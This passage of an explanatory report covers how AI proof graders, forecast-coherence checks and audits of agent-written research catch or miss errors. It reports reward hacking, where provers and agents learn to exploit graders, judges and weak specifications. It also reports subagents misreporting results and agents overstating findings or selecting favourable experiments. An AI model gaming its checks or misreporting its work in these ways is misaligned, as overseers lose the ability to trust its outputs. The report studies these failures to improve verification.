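A grader can be good at ranking models and still be unreliable on a single proof. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Google DeepMind, an automatic grader marked 840 solutions by 14 models. Its average scores for the models closely tracked the experts' averages, with correlations of 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. In another test, models sorted individual proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, and the best one matched the experts' category only 54.0% of the time. Each average in the first test covered 30 problems, so many individual errors canceled out. The automatic grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines, while the models in the sorting test saw only the problem and the proof.

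Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, provide one of the largest measurements of false acceptances. They had 48 experts mark more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems, which took over 1,000 hours. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models marked the same proofs, including these three:

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | All proofs passed | Share of passes that experts failed |
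|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 74.1% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 72.2% | about 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 90.2% | about 27% |

The last column follows from the published rates. The overall pass rates of GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 look close to the experts', but this is partly because their wrong rejections offset their wrong acceptances. (DeepSeek-V3 is a general model, not the specialised grader described above.)

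In *LemmaBench* (2026), which is closer to research level, experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model had accepted. They confirmed between 67% and 83%, depending on which model had written the proofs. These rates are similar to those in the table, although the sample is small.

Newer graders seem better, but they still fall short of experts. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on competition proofs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 87.7%, and the weakest open model scored 76.6%. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more wrong proofs.

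Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in solutions to six olympiad problems. They measured agreement between marks on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count more. Two experts marking the same 48 solutions reached 0.76. Under ordinary prompting, no model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, had the best scores in the paper's detailed comparison.

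The studies use different proofs and measures, so they don't show a clear trend. The two that best separate false acceptances from false rejections used models from before summer 2026, and the strongest current systems may do considerably better.

### What graders miss

Naik and colleagues found two common ways a grader accepts a bad proof. It may repeat the flawed step in its own review and approve it, or it may supply the missing argument and then mark the proof as complete. The second error resembles what happens when models silently correct faulty steps while translating them into Lean.

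Experts in the *QEDBENCH* study often failed proofs that relied on an unstated assumption. In one, the model assumed that a graph was finite so that its induction would end. Graders were especially generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. Two graders also gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. In graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found signs that its grader missed subtle errors in definitions.

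Automatic graders can also mark good proofs too harshly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes solutions that begin with a failed approach, then start again and succeed. Human markers judged the final argument, but the automatic grader deducted heavily for the false start.

A reference solution often helps a grader, but open problems don't have one. In the same study, a grader without a reference gave a Putnam proof 7 points out of 7. With a reference and a marking scheme, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

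Another remedy is to ask the grader more specific questions, and Naik and colleagues tested several prompts that do this. One asks for counterexamples to every lemma, and another checks whether each theorem's conditions hold. A third uses the grader's tendency to repair proofs by telling it to make the repair, then fail the proof if the repair was more than trivial. No single prompt caught every error, and strict prompts rejected many correct proofs.

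The final method calls the same model 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of proofs, the method raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%.

### What an acceptance is worth

If a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted proof is correct still depends on the share of graded proofs that are wrong, as with Amazon's checks.

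If half of 200 proofs are wrong, the grader accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 10 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 10% of the accepted proofs (10 of 105) are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 proofs are wrong, the same grader accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted proofs (90 of 185) are wrong.

This matters because developers often test graders on competition problems that models solve fairly often, then want to use them on problems that models rarely solve. In the university-level test, about a third of the proofs were wrong, as were about a sixth of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. If nine in ten proofs had been wrong and GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates had stayed the same, about four in five of the proofs it passed would have been wrong.

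A stricter grader can be worth having here even if it rejects many correct proofs. If a grader accepted 60% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones, it would accept 60 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones out of the same 1,000. It would reject 40 correct proofs, but about 87% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

### Many attempts, many gradings

The risk grows when a prover can try again. If it submits 20 independent wrong proofs to a grader that accepts 10% of wrong ones, the chance that at least one passes is

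1 − 0.9^20,

or about 88%. A user who sees only the accepted proof has no way to tell that 19 others failed. With GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate of 38%, five attempts would give a chance of about 91%.

One remedy is to grade each proof more than once. If three gradings were independent and a proof had to pass all of them, a wrong proof would pass only 0.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 wrong proofs passed would fall to about 2%. A correct proof would still pass about 86% of the time.

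DeepSeek's rule requires a proof to pass all 64 gradings. If the gradings were independent and a correct proof had a 95% chance of passing each one, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. The rule can work only if the grader accepts a correct proof almost every time, and a grader that consistent may also miss the same mistake almost every time. If its 10% false acceptance rate comes from always missing the flaw in one wrong proof in ten and always catching the flaw in the others, 64 gradings would be no better than one.

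Most graders probably fall between these extremes. Ospanov and colleagues found that replacing a single grading with a majority vote of 16 improved agreement with experts by only about 5% in relative terms. They had set the models to vary little between runs, which limits what repetition can add. Still, together with the gains from varied prompts, the result suggests that asking different questions helps more than repeating the same one.

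### Learning to satisfy the grader

A false acceptance rate measured before training may not hold during training. Suppose the words "by a standard argument" hide the gap in one of every seven wrong proofs, and the grader accepts 40% of these but only 5% of other wrong proofs. Its overall false acceptance rate is then 10%. Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, so if other attempts at a hard problem pass only 15% of the time, hiding the gap earns more reward and becomes more common, even if nobody intends it. The false acceptance rate then climbs towards 40%, although the grader hasn't changed.

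*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports a rise of this kind. The researchers trained a small prover of formal theorems partly on the verdicts of a learned evaluator, and used Lean to identify the evaluator's errors. The evaluator's false acceptance rate rose from 17.8% early in training to 25.7% after 125 steps and 28.9% after 250. The prover may have been learning to exploit the evaluator, or its wrong proofs may have become harder to tell from right ones as it improved. In either case, the early rate would have understated how often the evaluator later accepted wrong proofs.

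An experiment outside mathematics shows more clearly what can go wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which features of the request mattered. When the researchers rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, the model learned to cite almost everything. Its reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact reward, the true score rose to 0.871.

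In the same experiment, training with a language model as judge did no harm. A flawed reward seems to be dangerous mainly when it scores worse answers above better ones and the model can find the worse ones. This makes it hard to predict from a grader's error rate alone whether the grader is safe to train against.

Language models used as judges can be exploited. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs until the judge wrongly passed them. The researchers stopped this trick by adding a check on style.

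Revision can have a similar effect even without training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that a grader almost completely accepted deeply flawed proofs after a solver had revised them using the grader's feedback. Each revision removes a fault that the grader detects, so the remaining faults are those it misses. As a remedy, the paper proposes giving the solver only a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions. DeepSeek's search also revises proofs using the grader's reviews, which makes the mathematicians' marks at the end especially important.

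DeepSeek's main defence is to keep retraining the grader on the prover's newest proofs. At first, mathematicians labelled these proofs. In the last two rounds, a program labelled them using many reviews of each proof. If the second grader confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults in any review, the proof received a 1. The program discarded unclear cases or could send them to experts.

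Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with experts, but give no error rate. If every review missed a mistake in a proof, the next round of training would use that proof as an example of a correct one.

Developers may also choose weaker graders to save money, since training needs so many gradings. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small proof-writing model using GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, because it did about as well as the alternatives in the paper's tests and was much cheaper. Naik and colleagues found that small open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, were more likely than frontier models to accept flawed proofs.

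### When prover and grader share a mistake

A function whose graph has no breaks can have no well-defined slope anywhere. If a model has wrongly learned that such a function must have a slope somewhere, it may use that claim in a proof, and a grader that has learned the same error will approve the step. The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs. DeepSeek starts each round of prover training from the grader, and the final system uses a single model for writing and grading proofs.

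Shared mistakes also undermine the earlier calculations. If 20 proofs all rely on the same false lemma, they will tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes could be well below 88%. But if one passes, it will probably pass again when the same model regrades it.

Using a different model as grader should help, though models trained on similar text may accept many of the same claims. The evidence so far is indirect. Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders gave almost no extra credit to proofs from their own model family after adjusting for proof quality, but *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that some cheaper graders strongly favoured certain models' proofs. Neither finding shows how often two graders miss the same error, which one would need to know before treating their agreement as independent confirmation. In debate, one model argues against another's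 claim, which at least gives it an incentive to look for errors.

A formal proof of the doubtful step is the strongest remedy, because Lean's kernel doesn't rely on the models' judgment. A prover that tried to formalise the lemma about slopes would fail, and with enough attempts it could prove the lemma false. In the training experiment with the learned evaluator, a prover trained on both the evaluator's and Lean's verdicts solved 62.2% of test problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for one trained on Lean's verdicts alone. The evaluator's growing error rate therefore did little damage to the final result.

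But those proofs were already in Lean. If a proof is written in ordinary language, someone must first translate the doubtful step into Lean, which brings back the risk that they will silently correct an error.

A formal checker can also reward the wrong thing if the statement it checks is too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs along with proofs that they met their specifications. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. For example, if a specification requires only that a sorting program return an ordered list, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

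## AI forecasts: probabilities tested for coherence

A model that grades proofs at least has an argument to read. If an AI system says that a bill has a 40% chance of passing by June, its reasons give only inductive support, and there is no agreed way to work out whether they add up to 40% or to 30%. Waiting until June doesn't settle it either, because a 40% forecast is compatible with both outcomes. With hundreds of old forecasts, one can check whether events given 40% happened about 40% of the time, but this takes years for long-range questions. What one can do immediately is ask the system for related forecasts and test whether they are coherent. These are the main rules:

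- The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1.
- An event is no likelier than anything it implies. The bill can't be likelier to pass by June than by December.
- A conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts.
- The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If the bill has a 50% chance of reaching a vote, and an 80% chance of passing if it does, the chance of both is 40%.

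### A sure loss

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 that a bill will pass by June and 0.50 that it won't. Each probability can be treated as the price at which the forecaster would buy or sell a bet that returns $1 if it wins. The forecaster would pay $1.10 for both bets, but exactly one will win, so it would lose $0.10 whether or not the bill passes. If the probabilities summed to 0.90, a bettor could buy both bets from the forecaster for $0.90 and make a $0.10 profit. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

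Breaking the rule for conditional probabilities also allows one, though it takes three bets. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.50 to a vote and 0.80 to the bill's passing if there is a vote, but only 0.30 to both. A bet on "passes if there is a vote" is refunded if no vote takes place. These are the bettor's gains and losses:

| Bet | Vote, bill passes | Vote, bill fails | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|
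| Buy "vote and passes" at 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sell "passes if there is a vote" at 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 |
| Sell 0.8 of a bet on "vote" at 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

*Dutch Book Arguments* (Vineberg, 2016) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Bruno de Finetti published the theorem in 1937. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it this way: a finite set of forecasts allows no Dutch book if and only if some single probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. If the forecasts all come from one distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under it, and so does any combination of bets. A combination with zero expected profit can't make money in every outcome. The converse, that forecasts allow a Dutch book whenever no single distribution agrees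 with them all, is more useful to a checker, because a test that looks for every possible Dutch book will then catch any incoherence in the set.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster will buy or sell any of these bets at its stated probabilities, in any combination. People may refuse to bet, or may value the first pound more than the hundredth. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that such arguments rest on a connection between beliefs and preferences, though they are supposed to establish a standard for beliefs.

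This objection matters less for a check on an AI system's stated forecasts, since nobody needs the system to bet. The same point can also be made using accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the forecaster changed 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45, the sum of its two squared errors would fall from 0.41 to 0.405 if the bill passes, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would score better in every possible outcome.

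### Ten checks on language models

Language models usually answer each question in a separate session, so nothing forces their forecasts to be consistent with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether the forecasts were consistent. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All were about events in the spring and summer of 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

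GPT-4o then turned these into sets of logically related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions together with their "and" and "or" combinations. A model rated how relevant paired questions were to each other, to avoid unrelated pairings such as SpaceX's value given a change in Sri Lanka's rice production. Another check rejected sets whose questions didn't have the intended relation, because a "negation" with a slightly different deadline would make a coherent forecaster look incoherent.

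The researchers scored each set by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market that opened at the model's forecasts. If a model gives a to an event and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit in their market is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.50 score about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they score about 0.057, because a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 is a large change in the odds.

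OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed many of the checks. The table shows its failure rates on five of the ten checks and, across all forecasters, the correlation between incoherence and Brier score. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, site questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
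|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and what it implies | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is high, but it comes from few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues report that error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures in the last row. A second way of scoring incoherence, based on sampling error, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. On the news questions, more incoherence on the negation check, probably the most obvious check, went with better Brier scores.

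### Newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and looked for every possible Dutch book instead of applying a list of rules. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and the researchers asked for the probability of each in a separate session. A program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

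In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each of the first two outcomes and sells a third of a unit on the last makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does. This is also the smallest amount by which the forecasts must move to become coherent. Here, raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount is enough.

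The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lowest figure is far more than rounding could produce. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores but wouldn't justify incoherent forecasts.

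Most of the further experiments used gpt-oss-120B. It gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so randomness explains little of its incoherence, and averaging the runs made its forecasts only slightly more coherent. Irrelevant remarks affected coherence much more. The forecasts became less coherent when the person asking mentioned a phone battery at 70%, and much less coherent when the person offered an uninformed gut feeling of 70%.

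When all 14 questions were in one prompt, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. This helps anyone who wants a coherent set of forecasts, but a checker should ask the questions separately, because a model with all its numbers in one prompt can make them add up even if the forecasts are poor.

### Correcting the forecasts

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them coherent, but the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Their program generated a related question, such as the original's negation, asked the model to forecast both, and replaced its answers with the coherent pair that the trader would have chosen. The corrected forecasts did better on the check used to correct them, and better still when the researchers repeated the process, but they were not reliably better on other checks.

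Making forecasts coherent can make one of them less accurate, as an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these must be wrong, since anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong. A forecaster can't tell from the rules of probability alone which case applies.

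This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a coherent set always scores better, because that result is about the set's total score. In the example of the bill, changing 0.60 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse if the bill passes. The forecast for the negation improves by more, so the total score is better, but someone who asked only about the bill's passing still gets a worse forecast.

Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for evidence about which forecast to change. For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, and GPT-5.1 researched and answered them all. A smaller model then read the whole group, including GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revised each forecast. The researchers had trained this model to be accurate on past questions, to be coherent and to stay close to the original forecasts. They compared it with other methods on 1,587 newer questions:

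| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors on sums that should equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Of the two methods that removed all the measured incoherence, one had the smallest gain in accuracy and the other reduced accuracy. When the researchers withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from the trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. It seems that a conflict between two forecasts shows where to look for an error, and that resolving it depends mostly on the evidence behind the forecasts. Part of the gain must also come from training on real outcomes, which isn't specific to coherence.

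Training on outcomes can also improve coherence without aiming for it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reports

 a 15% fall in guaranteed profits on Paleka and colleagues' checks after researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict events. The model improved on most of the checks but got worse on negation.

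### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass all of these tests without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd, but no bettor can guarantee a profit against them, because they could all turn out to be correct. Coherence would therefore have a very high false acceptance rate as a test of accuracy.

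A forecaster that says 50% to everything is a more realistic worry, since a cautious model may drift towards that answer. It passes seven of the ten checks under the formulas that Paleka and colleagues use, including those for negation, rewording and conjunction. It fails three: the two on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and one that splits "P or Q" into "P" and "Q but not P". On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy when scored by guaranteed profit. This may be a coincidence, but a check is plausibly more informative if a forecaster can't pass it by always saying 50%.

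Training a model to be coherent rewards it for finding such shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second model to search for questions that the first is likely to answer inconsistently. This would at least make any fixed shortcut less useful.

A failed coherence test proves, before anyone knows the outcome, that at least one forecast is wrong. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks that could be run in 2024 on questions that resolve by or in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008. No expert could have marked those answers, but the checker only has to know how the questions are related, which is usually much easier than knowing how likely the events are.

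Someone still has to confirm those relations. Yuan and colleagues had a model screen the groups of related questions, then reviewed 150 of them by hand, 50 of each type, and found no mistakes. By the same calculation as for a clean sample of manuscripts, up to about 6% of the groups of each type could still be faulty.

### Consistency between choices

An AI system that acts for someone also makes choices, and these can conflict even if it never states a probability. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Economists call preferences inferred from choices revealed preferences. Sydney Afriat's theorem is the counterpart for choices of de Finetti's theorem on forecasts. It gives a condition on purchases at different prices and budgets that holds exactly when a single utility function (a numerical ranking of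 the options) could explain them all.

Language models do well on simple tests of this kind. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of 0.953 to 1.000 for four models choosing between risky options, where 1 means that one utility function fits every choice. People averaged 0.881 to 0.980 in comparable experiments.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test, based on the principle that a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements describing outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, changing only the feature that made the outcome desirable. Each statement and its six variants formed a ladder, and 100 ladders were kept after human review and an audit by GPT-5.5. Each model then compared every version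 with each of 30 unrelated statements 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. A ladder passed against a given statement if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Passed, without reasoning | Passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

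When these models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one at least 95% of the time, but they didn't keep to that order across separate comparisons. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B gave coherent probabilities when it was given all the questions at once. Results also varied a lot by subject. With reasoning, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom.

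The test is strict in that a model fails if, at any step, it chooses a better version less often than the one just below it, even though most of the curves rose overall. It can also be too lenient, since a model passes if its choices don't change from one step to the next. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a reliable trend in only 58% of cases with reasoning, the lowest share of any model. The lack of a trend is reasonable if the other statement was always much better or much worse, but a model whose choices were unaffected by the improvements would also pass.

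## Research by AI agents: conclusions audited against evidence

A coherence test can show that two forecasts conflict, but not that an experiment supports the conclusion a researcher draws from it. There are no agreed formal rules for checking that. A research paper combines data, code, statistics and judgments about what a result means, and a fault in any of them can make the conclusion wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write two papers and asked the people who knew the research questions best to review them.

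### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues took one question from each of two human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The AI agent therefore couldn't look up the answer or have learned it in training. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credit and full internet access. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

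The first question was whether one can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set in training. The second was how to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from its examples, and the agent's alarm had to go off only when accuracy fell.

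Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper a 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and both papers ran over the page limit.

The agents did all the research engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and bad code was not the main problem. A search of their logs found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it every time.

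The more serious faults were in what the agents concluded and how they chose their evidence:

- The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
- The personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model that had picked up only the vocabulary would score well.
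- The same agent failed to produce harmful behaviour in its models. Africa thought its small training sets were largely responsible, since such behaviour is hard to produce anyway.

The TabPFN agent could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer warned that failures of "six hand-designed statistics" did not establish that internal signals had no advantage. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations but still gave it the lowest score, because a caveat later in a paper doesn't correct a claim made in its introduction.

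The subagent reviewers never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show that AI review works. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

### How little two cases can show

If agents succeeded on half of all such questions, they would still fail two out of two a quarter of the time. By the 95% standard used earlier for samples of manuscripts, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. This calculation assumes the questions were chosen at random, but the researchers picked these two.

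The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. One member of the core team that ran the evaluation co-wrote the TabPFN paper. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. When it repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, most of the same failures appeared. They are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but the evaluation still covers only two research questions. The team plans further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

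The two cases are much better evidence that these faults occur, since one example is enough to show that. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger project with similar findings, in which AI agents produced 936 studies over 12 weeks. When evaluation relied on the text alone, the agents often overstated null findings, as the TabPFN agent did, and overlooked errors in experimental code. Running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review missed.

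A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), adds that two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with similar human papers. They gave the agents 9.32 out of 10 and the humans 7.23 for how well the claims matched the evidence. The judges probably worked only from the text, which would make these scores weak evidence, because text-only review had missed the flaws.

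### An audit in six steps

A reviewer can make an audit more systematic by following a fixed procedure:

1. List the paper's main claims.
2. Trace each claim to the data, code or argument that supports it.
3. Rerun whatever can be rerun.
4. Look for other explanations of the results.
5. Check that each conclusion is no wider than its evidence.
6. Record what remains unconfirmed.

The TabPFN paper is a good test case. Kirgis and colleagues have not released it, because the human paper on the same question is still unpublished, so an outsider has to rely on Nguyen's detailed review and their account of the logs. Nguyen's summary gives three main claims:

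- **A.** If the inputs look the same as before and only their relationship to the right answers has changed, no detector can notice.
- **B.** If the inputs have changed, signals from inside TabPFN do no better at detecting harmful changes than methods that ignore its internals.
- **C.** A simple test based on TabPFN's predictions beats two published detectors, Detectron and D3M.

Claim A needs no experiment. Suppose a bank's new loan applicants look just like its old ones, but more of them will default. The detector receives only the applications, so its data have the same distribution whether or not the default rate has changed, and any alarm would go off equally often in both cases. This argument is valid, but it requires the distribution of the applications to stay exactly the same, and real changes will often affect both the applications and the default rate.

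Claim B is based on experiments with signals that the agent designed by hand. Nguyen's review mentions four signals and the subagent's review mentions six statistics, so an auditor would first have to find out what the agent tested. Claim C is based on a table of results. The main text of the paper describes the test behind it as a statistical test borrowed from earlier work, but an appendix describes a fixed threshold on the fall in the model's confidence.

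Rerunning the code should show which test produced the table. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents provided a script to reproduce all their results. But even a perfect reproduction would leave a problem with claim C, because the agent wrote its own version of D3M, although the original code is public, and a poor imitation would be easier to beat. The auditor should run the original on the same data.

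The fourth step identifies several other explanations for the failures behind claim B. The agent may have designed the signals badly, or its experiments may have been too small to show an advantage. Most of the changes it tested were artificial, so a signal that failed on them might still work on real ones. The agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within the first 14 hours.

Artificial changes may also explain the success behind claim C. The score is the chance that the agent's test ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. The test scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, and the paper didn't compare it with Detectron or D3M on the real ones.

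At the fifth step, claim B is shown to be far too broad. A random sample of manuscripts can put a limit on the error rate among the rest, but the agent's signals were just the ones it happened to think of, not a random sample of all possible signals. Nguyen says that in his own experience these signals don't work, which supports the narrower claim about them but doesn't settle the general one.

The record of the audit might look like this:

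| Claim | What the evidence supports | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A | No detector can notice if the distribution of inputs is exactly the same | How often real changes are like this |
| B | The signals tested gave no advantage, mostly on artificial changes | Whether other signals, or better tests of these, would show one |
| C | The agent's test beat Detectron and the agent's version of D3M on artificial changes | Which test it was, and whether it beats the original D3M or works better on real changes |

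### What the paper doesn't contain

Tracing numbers to their sources is the easiest step to automate, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured what it catches. A program checked whether the numbers in a report agreed with the results file and the run's log. It flagged all 49 reports in which they disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. It came from a different company than the model that had written the work.

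Dong is an independent researcher who worked alone and tested one product. In another of the experiments, the model auditor read each piece of scientific code eight times and flagged 36% of the correct pieces, even after Dong had reworded the task to reduce false alarms.

A paper can also omit failed attempts that would change how readers interpret its successful result. Similarly, a user who sees only an accepted proof can't tell how many others the grader rejected.

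Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found this kind of selection in two open-source systems that write research papers. In both, the step that chose which experiments to report had access to the test results and favoured experiments that did well on them, even when their training or validation results were weak. A language-model auditor checking for this and three other methodological faults was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

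Logs help, but they take a long time to read. Kirgis and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on theirs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In *Auditing an AI Report and Verifying its Inferences* (2026), a commentary on financial reports, Blount warns that the human auditor becomes the bottleneck and may begin to sample the chain of reasoning instead of verifying it. He also recommends comparing the final prose with the original analysis, because an editor may remove a qualification or turn a limited observation into a general one.

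Blount's solution is to write each important inference in a formal language. In his example, under an approved rule, a certain combination of loan activity, supply and fees indicates a tightening market. As with Amazon's checks, a program can confirm that the conclusion follows from the rule and the recorded data, but it cannot confirm that the rule or the data are correct, so someone has to defend the rule separately.

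### Claims, arguments and evidence

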